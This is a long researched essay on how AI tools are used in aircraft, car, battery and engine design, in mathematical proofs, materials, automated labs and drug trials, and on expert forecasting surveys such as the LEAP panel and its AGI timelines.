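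The French company Mistral, better known for language models, entered the field by acquiring the startup Emmi AI. Mistral (2026) describes learned simulators that run in seconds on one GPU, and it wants each model to cover a whole family of designs. It also offers models that propose shapes and models that track a working turbine or battery from live sensor data. Mistral names Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy among its partners but does not mention any part they have designed with its models, so the list is evidence of interest more than of results.

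Mistral keeps traditional solvers for verification and unusual cases, and Thomas von Tschammer of Neural Concept told Genkina that AI will never fully replace simulation. Corbo disagrees and wants to remove numerical simulation from the engineer's workflow. He argues that a learned model can become more accurate than the solver it was trained on if engineers add a few experimental measurements, even if they don't know where the solver went wrong.

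For new aircraft, von Tschammer's position is easier to defend than Corbo's. Corbo has a point about measurements, because adding cyclone observations fixed a weakness that AI weather models had inherited from their training data. But without knowing why the solver was wrong, nobody can be sure that a correction learned from a few tests will hold for the next shape. A search for the best design also tends to find shapes whose performance the model overestimates, as the WingBench runs did, so something independent of the model has to check the chosen design.

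### Tools that propose a layout

The tools in car studios evaluate a shape that somebody has drawn. RTX, the parent company of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, has a program called DISCOVER that works at an earlier stage and selects an engine's components and how they connect. *AI search tool helps design next generation hydrogen jet engine* (Oxford, 2026) describes its use on HySIITE, a hydrogen-burning engine concept.

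The engine has about 70 components, and RTX calculated that they could fit together in about 10⁷⁵ ways. No computer could check these one at a time. DISCOVER applies rules about which connections make sense, and each rule can remove an enormous number of layouts at once. For example, a rule that air must pass through the compressor before the combustor would rule out half of all orderings of the components. Numerical models then estimate the efficiency, cost and reliability of the remaining layouts. The search ended with 4,202 feasible layouts. Engineers might previously have studied a handful in the same time.

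Engineers had already decided to recover waste heat by capturing water from the exhaust and injecting it as steam, because the usual heat exchangers are bulky. DISCOVER's results suggested the value of a smaller engine core, which makes the water easier to capture. The steam in turn helps the small core run efficiently. RTX then tested the concept on rigs, but not in a complete engine. According to RTX, the design could improve performance by about 35% and almost eliminate nitrogen oxide emissions. Commercial hydrogen aircraft remain decades away.

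DISCOVER is the best industrial example of software that helped make a conceptual design decision. RTX has also used it on aircraft galleys and on a power and cooling system for the US Air Force. It is AI in an older sense, combining written rules with ordinary models, and only its successor is due to use machine learning. It does not yet consider how easy a layout is to manufacture, but RTX engineers hope to add this.

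GE Aerospace has used generative AI for a similar task, producing a preliminary layout for a hypersonic ramjet, an engine that compresses air by flying through it at more than five times the speed of sound. Military + Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace demonstrates AI-assisted hypersonic propulsion design* reports that the layout met the requirements in a proof-of-concept study. Engineers would still have to analyse it in detail, build it and test it.

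P-1 AI is building Archie, an agent meant to work like a junior engineer. Brodsky explains in *The age of physical AI* that Archie chooses among existing drawing programs and solvers, and uses graph neural networks for quick estimates. These networks treat a product as a set of connected parts and pass information along the connections. The company began with data-centre cooling systems, where Archie is learning to balance airflow against cost, noise and size, using models of fans, compressors and heat exchangers.

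Since real designs are scarce, P-1 AI trains its agent, Archie, on artificial ones, including some that look wrong so that it also learns what fails. Aleksa Gordić, a co-founder, acknowledges that the approach starts to fail when the artificial designs differ too much from known ones. Cooling systems are a reasonable place to start because they consist mostly of standard parts with well-understood behaviour. Success there would be some evidence that Archie could design a whole aircraft, since it would be handling complete systems, but weight matters less in a cooling unit than in an aircraft.

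Prometheus is much better funded but has shown much less. Jeff Bezos, its co-chief executive, said in May 2026 that it was building an "artificial general engineer", which he likened to a very modern version of computer-aided design. Outsiders had assumed the company was involved in robotics, which he denied. GeekWire (2026) puts its staff at about 120 and its initial funding at $6.2 billion, followed by a reported $10 billion round. Bezos said it was too early to give details, so the company's claims cannot yet be tested.

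### One analysis and a whole product

The companies' time savings refer to very different amounts of work. All the figures in this table come from the company or agency concerned.

| Project | What the figure covers | Before | With the new method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Dallara | Comparing versions of one car part | A few hours | About 10 seconds | Early result |
| GM | Drag of one car shape | About two weeks | Minutes | In use |
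| GE Aerospace | One preliminary ramjet layout | Weeks or months | Seconds | Proof of concept |
| Flexcompute and Northrop Grumman | Preparing a space mission | Months | Up to 100 times shorter | "Could" |
| PhysicsX | An early aeroplane design | Months | A few days | Promise at launch |
| NNSA, Aires Tide | A flight test vehicle | Not given | One-seventh of the time | Flown |
| GM | A complete new car | Four to five years | About two years | Target |

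The reductions in time are enormous for a single analysis but only twofold to sevenfold for a whole product, as one would expect, because analysis is only part of the work. If a car takes four and a half years, or 234 weeks, and the stylists stop ten times to wait two weeks for a drag result, instant results would save 20 weeks, or about 9%. GM's target of two years means removing about 130 weeks, so at least 110 would have to come from other changes. GM's stylists kept working while they waited, so instant results would save even less time and would mainly lead to better choices.

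GM has other sources of savings in mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs*, describes weekly reviews of whatever is slowing each project and factory teams that rehearse assembly on digital models. Jalopnik's *GM Fully Believes AI Will Help Make Its Cars Better And Faster* expresses doubt that simulated roads can capture how unpredictable real ones are, and questions whether faster design will produce better cars. No car has yet gone through the whole shortened process, so the two-year figure is a plan.

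PhysicsX argues in *The Real Promise of Physics AI Isn't Faster Simulation* that speeding up one analysis matters less than fixing the way engineering is split between specialist teams and programs, whose data are in incompatible formats and hard to reuse. Similarly, agents in EngiWorld did worst when they had to pass work through several programs. This split is harder to fix than a slow analysis, and nobody has yet published a measurement of how much time a shared physics model saves across a complete aircraft programme.

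### Factories, suppliers and tests

Spakovszky concluded from the JARVIS Challenge that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, limited the teams' speed. The teams had access to MIT's machine shops and almost unlimited AI, but they still had to wait for parts. AI searches found suppliers quickly, but those suppliers had no interest in a student project with a tight deadline. The suppliers who delivered already knew someone on the team.

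GM's new battery shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. GM simulated more than 300,000 designs before it built a cell. The simulations took 300 million processor-hours, or about 1,000 per design, which suggests that GM used ordinary solvers rather than learned ones. The team went from the first concept of the battery pack to formal approval in one month, but volume production will not begin until 2028.

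Part of the reason is that engineers have to make the cells and wear them out. GM chose a manganese-rich chemistry that has tended to lose voltage and fail after too few charges, and it believes it has solved this. A cell that takes three hours to charge and three to discharge completes four cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take about 250 days. Engineers can charge the cell faster, but then it ages differently. GM's $900 million cell centre in Michigan, which is meant to prove that the chemistry works, should eventually make a couple of thousand cells a day.

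New types of aircraft run into similar delays. Aurora Flight Sciences is building the X-65, an experimental aircraft that steers with jets of air instead of moving flaps, for the US defence research agency DARPA. It was due to fly in summer 2025. New Atlas' *Radical aircraft that could make flaps obsolete is almost ready to fly* (2026) reports that cost overruns, technical problems and supply shortages pushed the target to the end of 2026. On early flights it will carry ordinary control surfaces as a backup, so that engineers can see how well the air jets work before relying on them. Venom flew within 71 days partly because it avoided this kind of novelty.

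Engines take even longer. Boom Supersonic announced the engine for its planned supersonic airliner in 2022. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the prototype core, which consists of the compressor, combustor and turbine, first ran in November 2026. The complete engine has not yet run. Neither Boom's engine nor the X-65 was designed by AI, but an AI-designed engine or aircraft would also need castings, suppliers and test stands.

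3D printing can remove some of this delay, as it did for Venom and Aires Tide, because a printer needs no special tooling for each new part. It helps least with parts that have to last for decades. Printed metal can contain tiny pores that cracks grow from, so engineers have to test such parts to show that they will survive. Venom and Aires Tide are uncrewed prototypes and did not need the certification an airliner needs to carry passengers.

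Some certification tests can't go much faster, however good the design is. To show that an airframe will not crack in service, manufacturers typically load a full-size one repeatedly to simulate takeoff, cruise and landing. If an airliner is meant to make 60,000 flights, simulating twice that many at one every five minutes takes about 14 months without a break. If a crack appears halfway through, engineers may have to redesign the part. A learned simulator could help them do that in days, but they would still have to make and test the new part.

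## What AI tools for scientific discovery have delivered

The jet engines, batteries and prototypes that companies and students built with AI all had to wait for physical tests. Anandkumar thinks a shortage of cheap tests, rather than of ideas, also holds back science as a whole. If discovery is a search for a needle in a haystack, she writes, it "does not help if AI gives you a vastly bigger haystack".

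If one test costs c and a fraction p of the ideas are right, each success costs c/p on average. With tests at $10,000 each and one right idea in a hundred, a success costs $1 million. An AI that proposes ten times as many ideas of the same quality doesn't change that figure. It lowers the cost per success only if its ideas are better than people's, which raises p, or if it makes testing cheaper, which lowers c. Anandkumar expects the largest gain to come from cheaper testing through simulation.

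### Mathematics, where a test takes minutes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it in about six weeks with the company's language model, Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the avenues to explore, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Near the end, by his own account, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof fills about 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, had declared it correct.

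The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and a large computer calculation. After years of review, the referees at a leading journal still couldn't certify the whole proof. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

A proof checker needs the proof in a formal language, in steps small enough to check mechanically. For example, to prove that two even numbers always have an even sum, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, then rewrites 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), which is even by definition. The kernel, the small core of the proof checker Lean, confirms that the definition of "even" allows the first step and that an established rule of algebra allows the second. These checks prove the claim for infinitely many pairs of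 numbers. Checking a proof of 17 million lines takes longer but works the same way. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), two independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof in about 3 and 28 minutes.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. People also had to check that the code proved the right statement. According to the Lean community's account, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the hypothesis exactly as worded there.

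A proof from September 2026 is closer to aircraft because it concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, the full equations for the motion of air and other fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, by one of the company's internal systems, that it can, with the speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 agents worked on it at once, reached a proof after 88 hours, and spent another 17 writing it in Lean and checking it.

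Kovac (2026), in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, asked specialists what the proof changes for engineers. "Not much," said Justin Beroz, who runs the turbulence company ReynKo. The flow in the proof is highly contrived, and the equations are an approximation that treats air as continuous. Air molecules travel less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so the equations would stop describing a vortex that shrank towards that size long before its speed became infinite.

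Mathematicians are now certain of some results well before they understand the proofs. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem in a different way. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of his own proof.

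These results support half of Anandkumar's argument. Quick tests do seem to be what lets language models succeed, because a model can produce thousands of wrong arguments without much harm if a program reliably rejects them. She saw this early, and her group built LeanDojo, the first open-source framework to combine language models with Lean. But mathematics was short of ideas, which AI supplied. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years because nobody had found a proof, not because checking one was slow.

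People disagree about how far this carries over to other fields. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as expecting the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill doesn't reach far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Both could be right, since few questions outside those domains can be tested as definitely as a proof can in Lean.

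In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that it is unlikely to change how physicists work. Experiments had confirmed the theory's predictions long before.

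### Materials: 2.2 million predictions

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system of neural networks, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. The company described this as "equivalent to nearly 800 years’ worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media. A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. The networks estimated each crystal's energy, and density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics, then calculated it more accurately. A wing designer can pair a learned simulator with a solver in the same way.

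Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), reviewed part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They examined the first 250 entries of a public selection of about 2,000, then ten entries picked at random from the full database of 384,870. All ten of the random picks had a recognisable relative among already recorded crystals. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a relative, ten out of ten would happen less than 5% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time.

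They traced much of the problem to the DFT calculation, which describes a crystal at absolute zero, where even a tiny energy advantage decides how the atoms arrange themselves. One predicted compound contains terbium and samarium, two metals that are almost interchangeable, and the calculation puts them in separate positions. Suppose this order lowers the energy by 0.005 electronvolts per metal atom. Chemists make such compounds in a furnace, and heat favours disorder. For a random half-and-half mixture, the advantage of disorder is kT ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin this is 0.06 electronvolts, twelve times the advantage of order. The metals would mix, and the "new" crystal would be a variant of a known one.

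The same flaw shows in the statistics. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's database, which make up about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in real crystals lacks one, and that type accounts for 1% of real crystals. Another 11% or so of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which hardly anyone could use. These checks required only a search of existing records and some chemical knowledge, not a laboratory, so Google could easily have improved its list before publishing it.

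Anandkumar cites this critique and Mark Peplow's 2025 review of the field in *Nature* for her statement that experiments showed many of the AI-discovered materials did not function as predicted. But Cheetham and Seshadri ran no experiments, and they mainly objected that the compounds are not new or could not form as described. They also called the approach promising and were impressed that it could find new compositions within a known family of crystals. Two years on, *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports calls for the journal to retract the GNoME paper because many of its crystals duplicate known ones.

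Smaller searches that ended with laboratory tests have held up better. CHIP's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026) describes two new superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Machine learning picked out the candidates, quantum calculations narrowed them down, and a team at Rice University made the compounds and confirmed that they superconduct, which nobody had measured before. They do so only below 0.81 and 0.95 kelvin, so they have no obvious use.

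Language models also have trouble getting from a calculated candidate to a material that can be made. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test run by the company Discovered Materials, asked seven models to find new materials that conduct heat but not electricity, for stacking computer chips. All seven found candidates that passed the calculations, averaging 1.3 to 4.0 per run. Only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, had a plausible way to make it, and the company is still trying to confirm its materials in the laboratory.

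Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks five or six years of intense activity have brought no major breakthrough in materials (冀, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗？*). According to the article, materials usually take 10 to 20 years to go from laboratory discovery to engineering use. A US programme set out in 2011 to halve that time, but no country has generally managed to do so. Jeffrey Snyder of Northwestern University is more hopeful and thinks an alloy that once took 20 years might now take between six months and three years. Aircraft makers would benefit greatly if he is right, but he gives no example in the article.

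### Laboratories that run themselves

If making and measuring things is the slow part, robots could speed it up. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses them to make and measure powders. According to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern, AI chooses the target and the recipe, and a robot arm weighs, mixes and heats the ingredients. The system then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, which uses the angles at which a powder deflects X-rays to work out how its atoms are spaced. In 2023 the researchers reported 41 new compounds from the first 17 days.

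Other chemists objected within days that people had already made some of the 41 materials. The researchers replied by explaining what they had meant by "novelty". Chemists agree that the robot made powders quickly but disagree about what the powders were. They are hard to identify because metals with nearly the same number of electrons deflect X-rays almost equally. A crystal with those metals in an orderly arrangement and one with them mixed up can therefore give very similar patterns. Judging the result remained the weak point even with an automated furnace.

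At A-Lab's rate of 41 compounds in 17 days, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make the 380,000 crystals on GNoME's stable list. This is good evidence for Anandkumar's haystack argument. It also shows why a better filter would be so useful, since a list a thousand times shorter would take about five months.

One famous estimate of how much AI speeds up work in a real laboratory warrants caution. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists in stages. Staging is a strong design because scientists still waiting for the tool serve as a comparison group. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* is one of the articles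 that presented the study as sound evidence.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper's removal. Nobody outside had been able to check the data, because the company was unnamed. Many people presumably repeated the figures because they were believable and the method looked careful. The time savings that GM, PhysicsX and the NNSA report may well be real, but no outsider has seen the records behind them either.

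### Medicine: hypotheses in the dish

Google's Co-Scientist was one of two systems from 2025 used to test whether language models can propose good experiments in biology. It is a group of agents that write hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank them, and *Nature* published a paper on it in 2026. Its developers asked it for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of its suggestions suppressed leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. It also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, matching one that a team in London had found but not yet published.

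Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, carried out more of the research cycle. It searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested the drugs it proposed, and Robin analysed the results. In the next round it suggested ripasudil, a drug already used for another eye disease, which helped the cells clear debris when tested.

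Anandkumar herself cites Robin as a success "in specific cases". Robin is a mild counterexample to her haystack comparison, because a system that reads widely and ranks its ideas can leave fewer to search through. But people ran the experiments for both systems, and the evidence comes from cells in dishes. Many drugs that work in a dish do nothing for patients.

### Medicine: drugs in patients

Drug companies have to show in three phases of trials that a medicine works in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which lists drugs that AI helped to discover or design, gives the US regulator's rough figures for how many drugs get through each phase. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) report success rates for drugs from AI companies.

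| Phase | Question | All drugs, rough share that pass | Drugs from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 70% | 80% to 90% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | 33% | 40% (2024 analysis), 45% (2026 report) |
| 3 | Does it beat the alternative? | 25% to 30% | Too few to say |

The advantage in phase 2 depends on the comparison. PYMNTS compares the 45% with an industry figure of 29%, while in the 2024 analysis 40% was no better than the rate for ordinary drug development. Both the 45% and the 40% are based on few drugs. The phase 1 advantage looks more solid but adds little by itself. At these rates, about six of every 100 ordinary drugs that enter trials are left at the end. If 85 instead of 70 passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, about eight would be left.

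It makes sense that AI would help most in phase 1, because safety depends partly on the molecule, for instance on whether it sticks to the wrong proteins, and computers can model molecules. Whether a disease improves depends on the whole patient. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said at a conference in Shanghai that there are good computer models for atoms, electrons and proteins, but not for people. So c is still enormous for whole patients, where it matters most. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, while AI investment goes mainly to designing molecules.

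By 18 November 2026 the US regulator had approved no AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment with a decision due in early 2027, though people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered. Its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, an approach similar to the one Anandkumar recommends. Other candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

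Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine meant to treat a scarring disease of the lungs, is the clearest test of AI drug discovery. Insilico says that AI both chose the protein to target and designed the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company went from choosing the protein to a drug candidate in 18 months, where traditional methods would have needed three to four years. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung function improved more at higher doses. A phase 3 trial has now begun at 47 sites in China, with 320 patients who each take the treatment for 52 weeks, and should run until the end of 2029. AI may have saved about two years at the start, but the final trial will take about three years however the drug was discovered.

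Some companies are trying to lower c by simulating the patients. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials before the results came out. It got five of the first six right, and wrongly predicted that a heart drug would succeed. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is interesting but far from proof.

### Where aircraft design falls

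Aircraft designers are much better off than drug companies because solvers and learned simulators can already run some tests at low cost, including the one for cruise drag. But a solver is a much less reliable check than a proof checker. Lean rejects every wrong proof, so ten thousand agents can submit attempts for days and any proof that passes is correct. A long search against a solver can instead end on a design that scores well because of the solver's errors, as GNoME's ordered crystals did because of what the DFT calculation leaves out. More computing therefore makes an independent test more necessary in engineering.

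Beroz, who works on turbulence, told Kovac that a new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and that roughly half of the time and money goes on wind tunnels and on building and testing physical prototypes. If this rough estimate is right, an AI that did everything else instantly and for free would still leave five years and $15 billion of development. Beroz blames poor software for the testing, so his estimate supports Anandkumar's programme, since accurate simulation could reduce the half that better design alone can't. Certification would still require some tests on the real aircraft.

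How much testing an accurate simulator could replace also depends on the aircraft. For a longer version of an existing airliner, engineers can check the simulator against years of flight data from the original to find its errors. They have little such data for a blended wing body, so they would have to build and fly one to find out how far to trust the calculations. A-Lab's critics similarly wanted better measurements before accepting that a crystal was new.

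## Forecasts that are still open

Even a perfect aircraft design would have to wait for tests and certification, and a perfect drug design for trials. Forecasters have still put dates on much of what AI might do, some in expert surveys and others, who run AI companies, in interviews. None of the surveys described here included a question about when AI will design an aircraft or an engine, so the closest forecasts are about science, medicine and AI in general.

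### How the LEAP panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most careful of these surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and asks the same people new questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Aerospace engineers are not one of its groups, so a question about aircraft would go mostly to people who have never designed one.

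Each wave has five or six questions. The institute supplies background data and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. For an event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give a middle estimate, a low one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the typical expert spends 44 minutes on each.

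The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest answers. The Brier score is the classic example. Suppose a panellist believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the panellist expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability, q, equals the probability the forecaster believes, p. Someone who believes 23% expects a penalty of about 0.18 for reporting 23% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. The incentive to report honestly is weaker for distant dates, because nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until then. Murphy's team hopes that accuracy on short-term questions will show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

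People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Among the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts but 8% of those who answered. Murphy's team gave some answers more weight to correct for this, and the results barely changed, but weighting can't correct for differences the team did not measure.

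### Science and medicine

The second wave, from August and September 2025, covered AI in science. Proofs by OpenAI and Alpöge have already overtaken its forecasts for famous mathematics problems, but two of its other forecasts are still open.

The first open forecast is for the share of scientific papers that involve AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts expected this share in physics, materials science and medicine to rise from about 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 15% to 50%. A paper counts if its abstract contains a term from a list of AI vocabulary. Some experts gave low forecasts because they think AI will become so ordinary that scientists stop mentioning it, as they did with computers.

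This is the LEAP question closest to Anandkumar's programme, and panellists who gave high forecasts mentioned inverse design and AI-assisted simulation among the likely uses. But the question measures how widely scientists use AI, so a paper about a learned simulator that failed would count as much as one about a simulator that produced a better wing.

In the other open forecast, the median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs will bring in 5% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. As a reason for the slow start, Murphy's team told panellists that a drug takes 10.5 years on average to go from the start of phase 1 trials to approval. Nearly all the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 were already in trials when the panel answered, so faster discovery can't add many more by then.

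For 2040 the superforecasters predicted 45%, although they usually expect less from AI than the experts do. The public predicted 15%. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as using AI. Under the resolution criteria, a drug counts if its developer reports at least one significant use of AI, and some panellists asked whether older statistical methods qualify.

Murphy's team also separated disagreement from uncertainty. If two experts both say "25%, give or take 10 points", all the variation is uncertainty. If one is sure of 5% and the other is sure of 45%, it is all disagreement, and at least one of them is badly wrong. For drug sales in 2040, disagreement and uncertainty each accounted for about half the variation.

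In the tenth wave of its expert survey, in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 as 1.65 million if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million deaths in 2023. Yet many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high. Factories and test stands limit aircraft development in a similar way.

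### AI research and general AI

The panel's fourth survey wave, in late 2025, was about AI's effect on AI research. The panel's 2030 forecast for a hard coding test came true soon after the survey closed, but its forecasts about companies are still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gives a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a value of $10 billion. When an interviewer at Sequoia asked Paul Eremenko of P-1 AI a similar question, about one-person equivalents of Airbus, he declined to predict so far ahead. Three tiny software companies could fulfill the panel's forecast, so it is weak evidence about aircraft makers.

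In a separate study with the institute, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research. METR decided that no single benchmark could measure this, so it asked them to imagine a panel of experts comparing the economic value of models.

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

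The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's headline date of 2050 therefore applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because the medians come from different people.

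The definition covers most of an aerospace engineer's desk work, but not wind-tunnel or flight tests. An AI that meets it must also outperform lawyers, accountants and other desk workers, so AI could become good at aircraft design long before AGI arrives. The panel's date is therefore closer to a latest date for that skill than a forecast of when AI will have it.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
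|---|---|---|---|
| AI does software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Three companies with five or fewer employees are worth $10 billion each | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AGI exists, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not reported |

The forecast for eight-hour tasks may prove too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could do with 80% success was about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Reaching eight hours from there would take fewer than one and a half more doublings.

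The eighth wave also repeated a mid-2025 question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On the question's scale, which runs to 10, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are modest, and the panel answered before the proofs of autumn 2026.

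### The dispute over the scenario question

In its first wave, LEAP asked panellists how likely slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's general progress were by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. This is the closest LEAP comes to the claim that AI could design a whole aircraft. Murphy and colleagues first reported that experts, on average, gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

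The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A poll-based model that predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote might put that candidate's chance of winning at 80%.

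A blogger worked out how large the difference could be (titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*). Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average of the two vote shares, weighted by their probabilities:

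0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

By the same reasoning, if every expert had expected the panel to vote this way, an average answer of 23% would mean they saw only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. The average answer would equal their estimated chance of rapid progress only if they expected the panel to be unanimous and correct.

Nobody knows how many panellists reasoned like this. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, and titotal thinks many others gave their own probability of each scenario. If so, the original wording was roughly right by accident. The 23% could therefore reflect quite different beliefs.

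The institute accepted the criticism and had corrected the report by December 2025. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the format because they can score a vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. They also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions. That seems fair, but this is the question most people would quote. A better survey would ask for both numbers, as titotal suggests.

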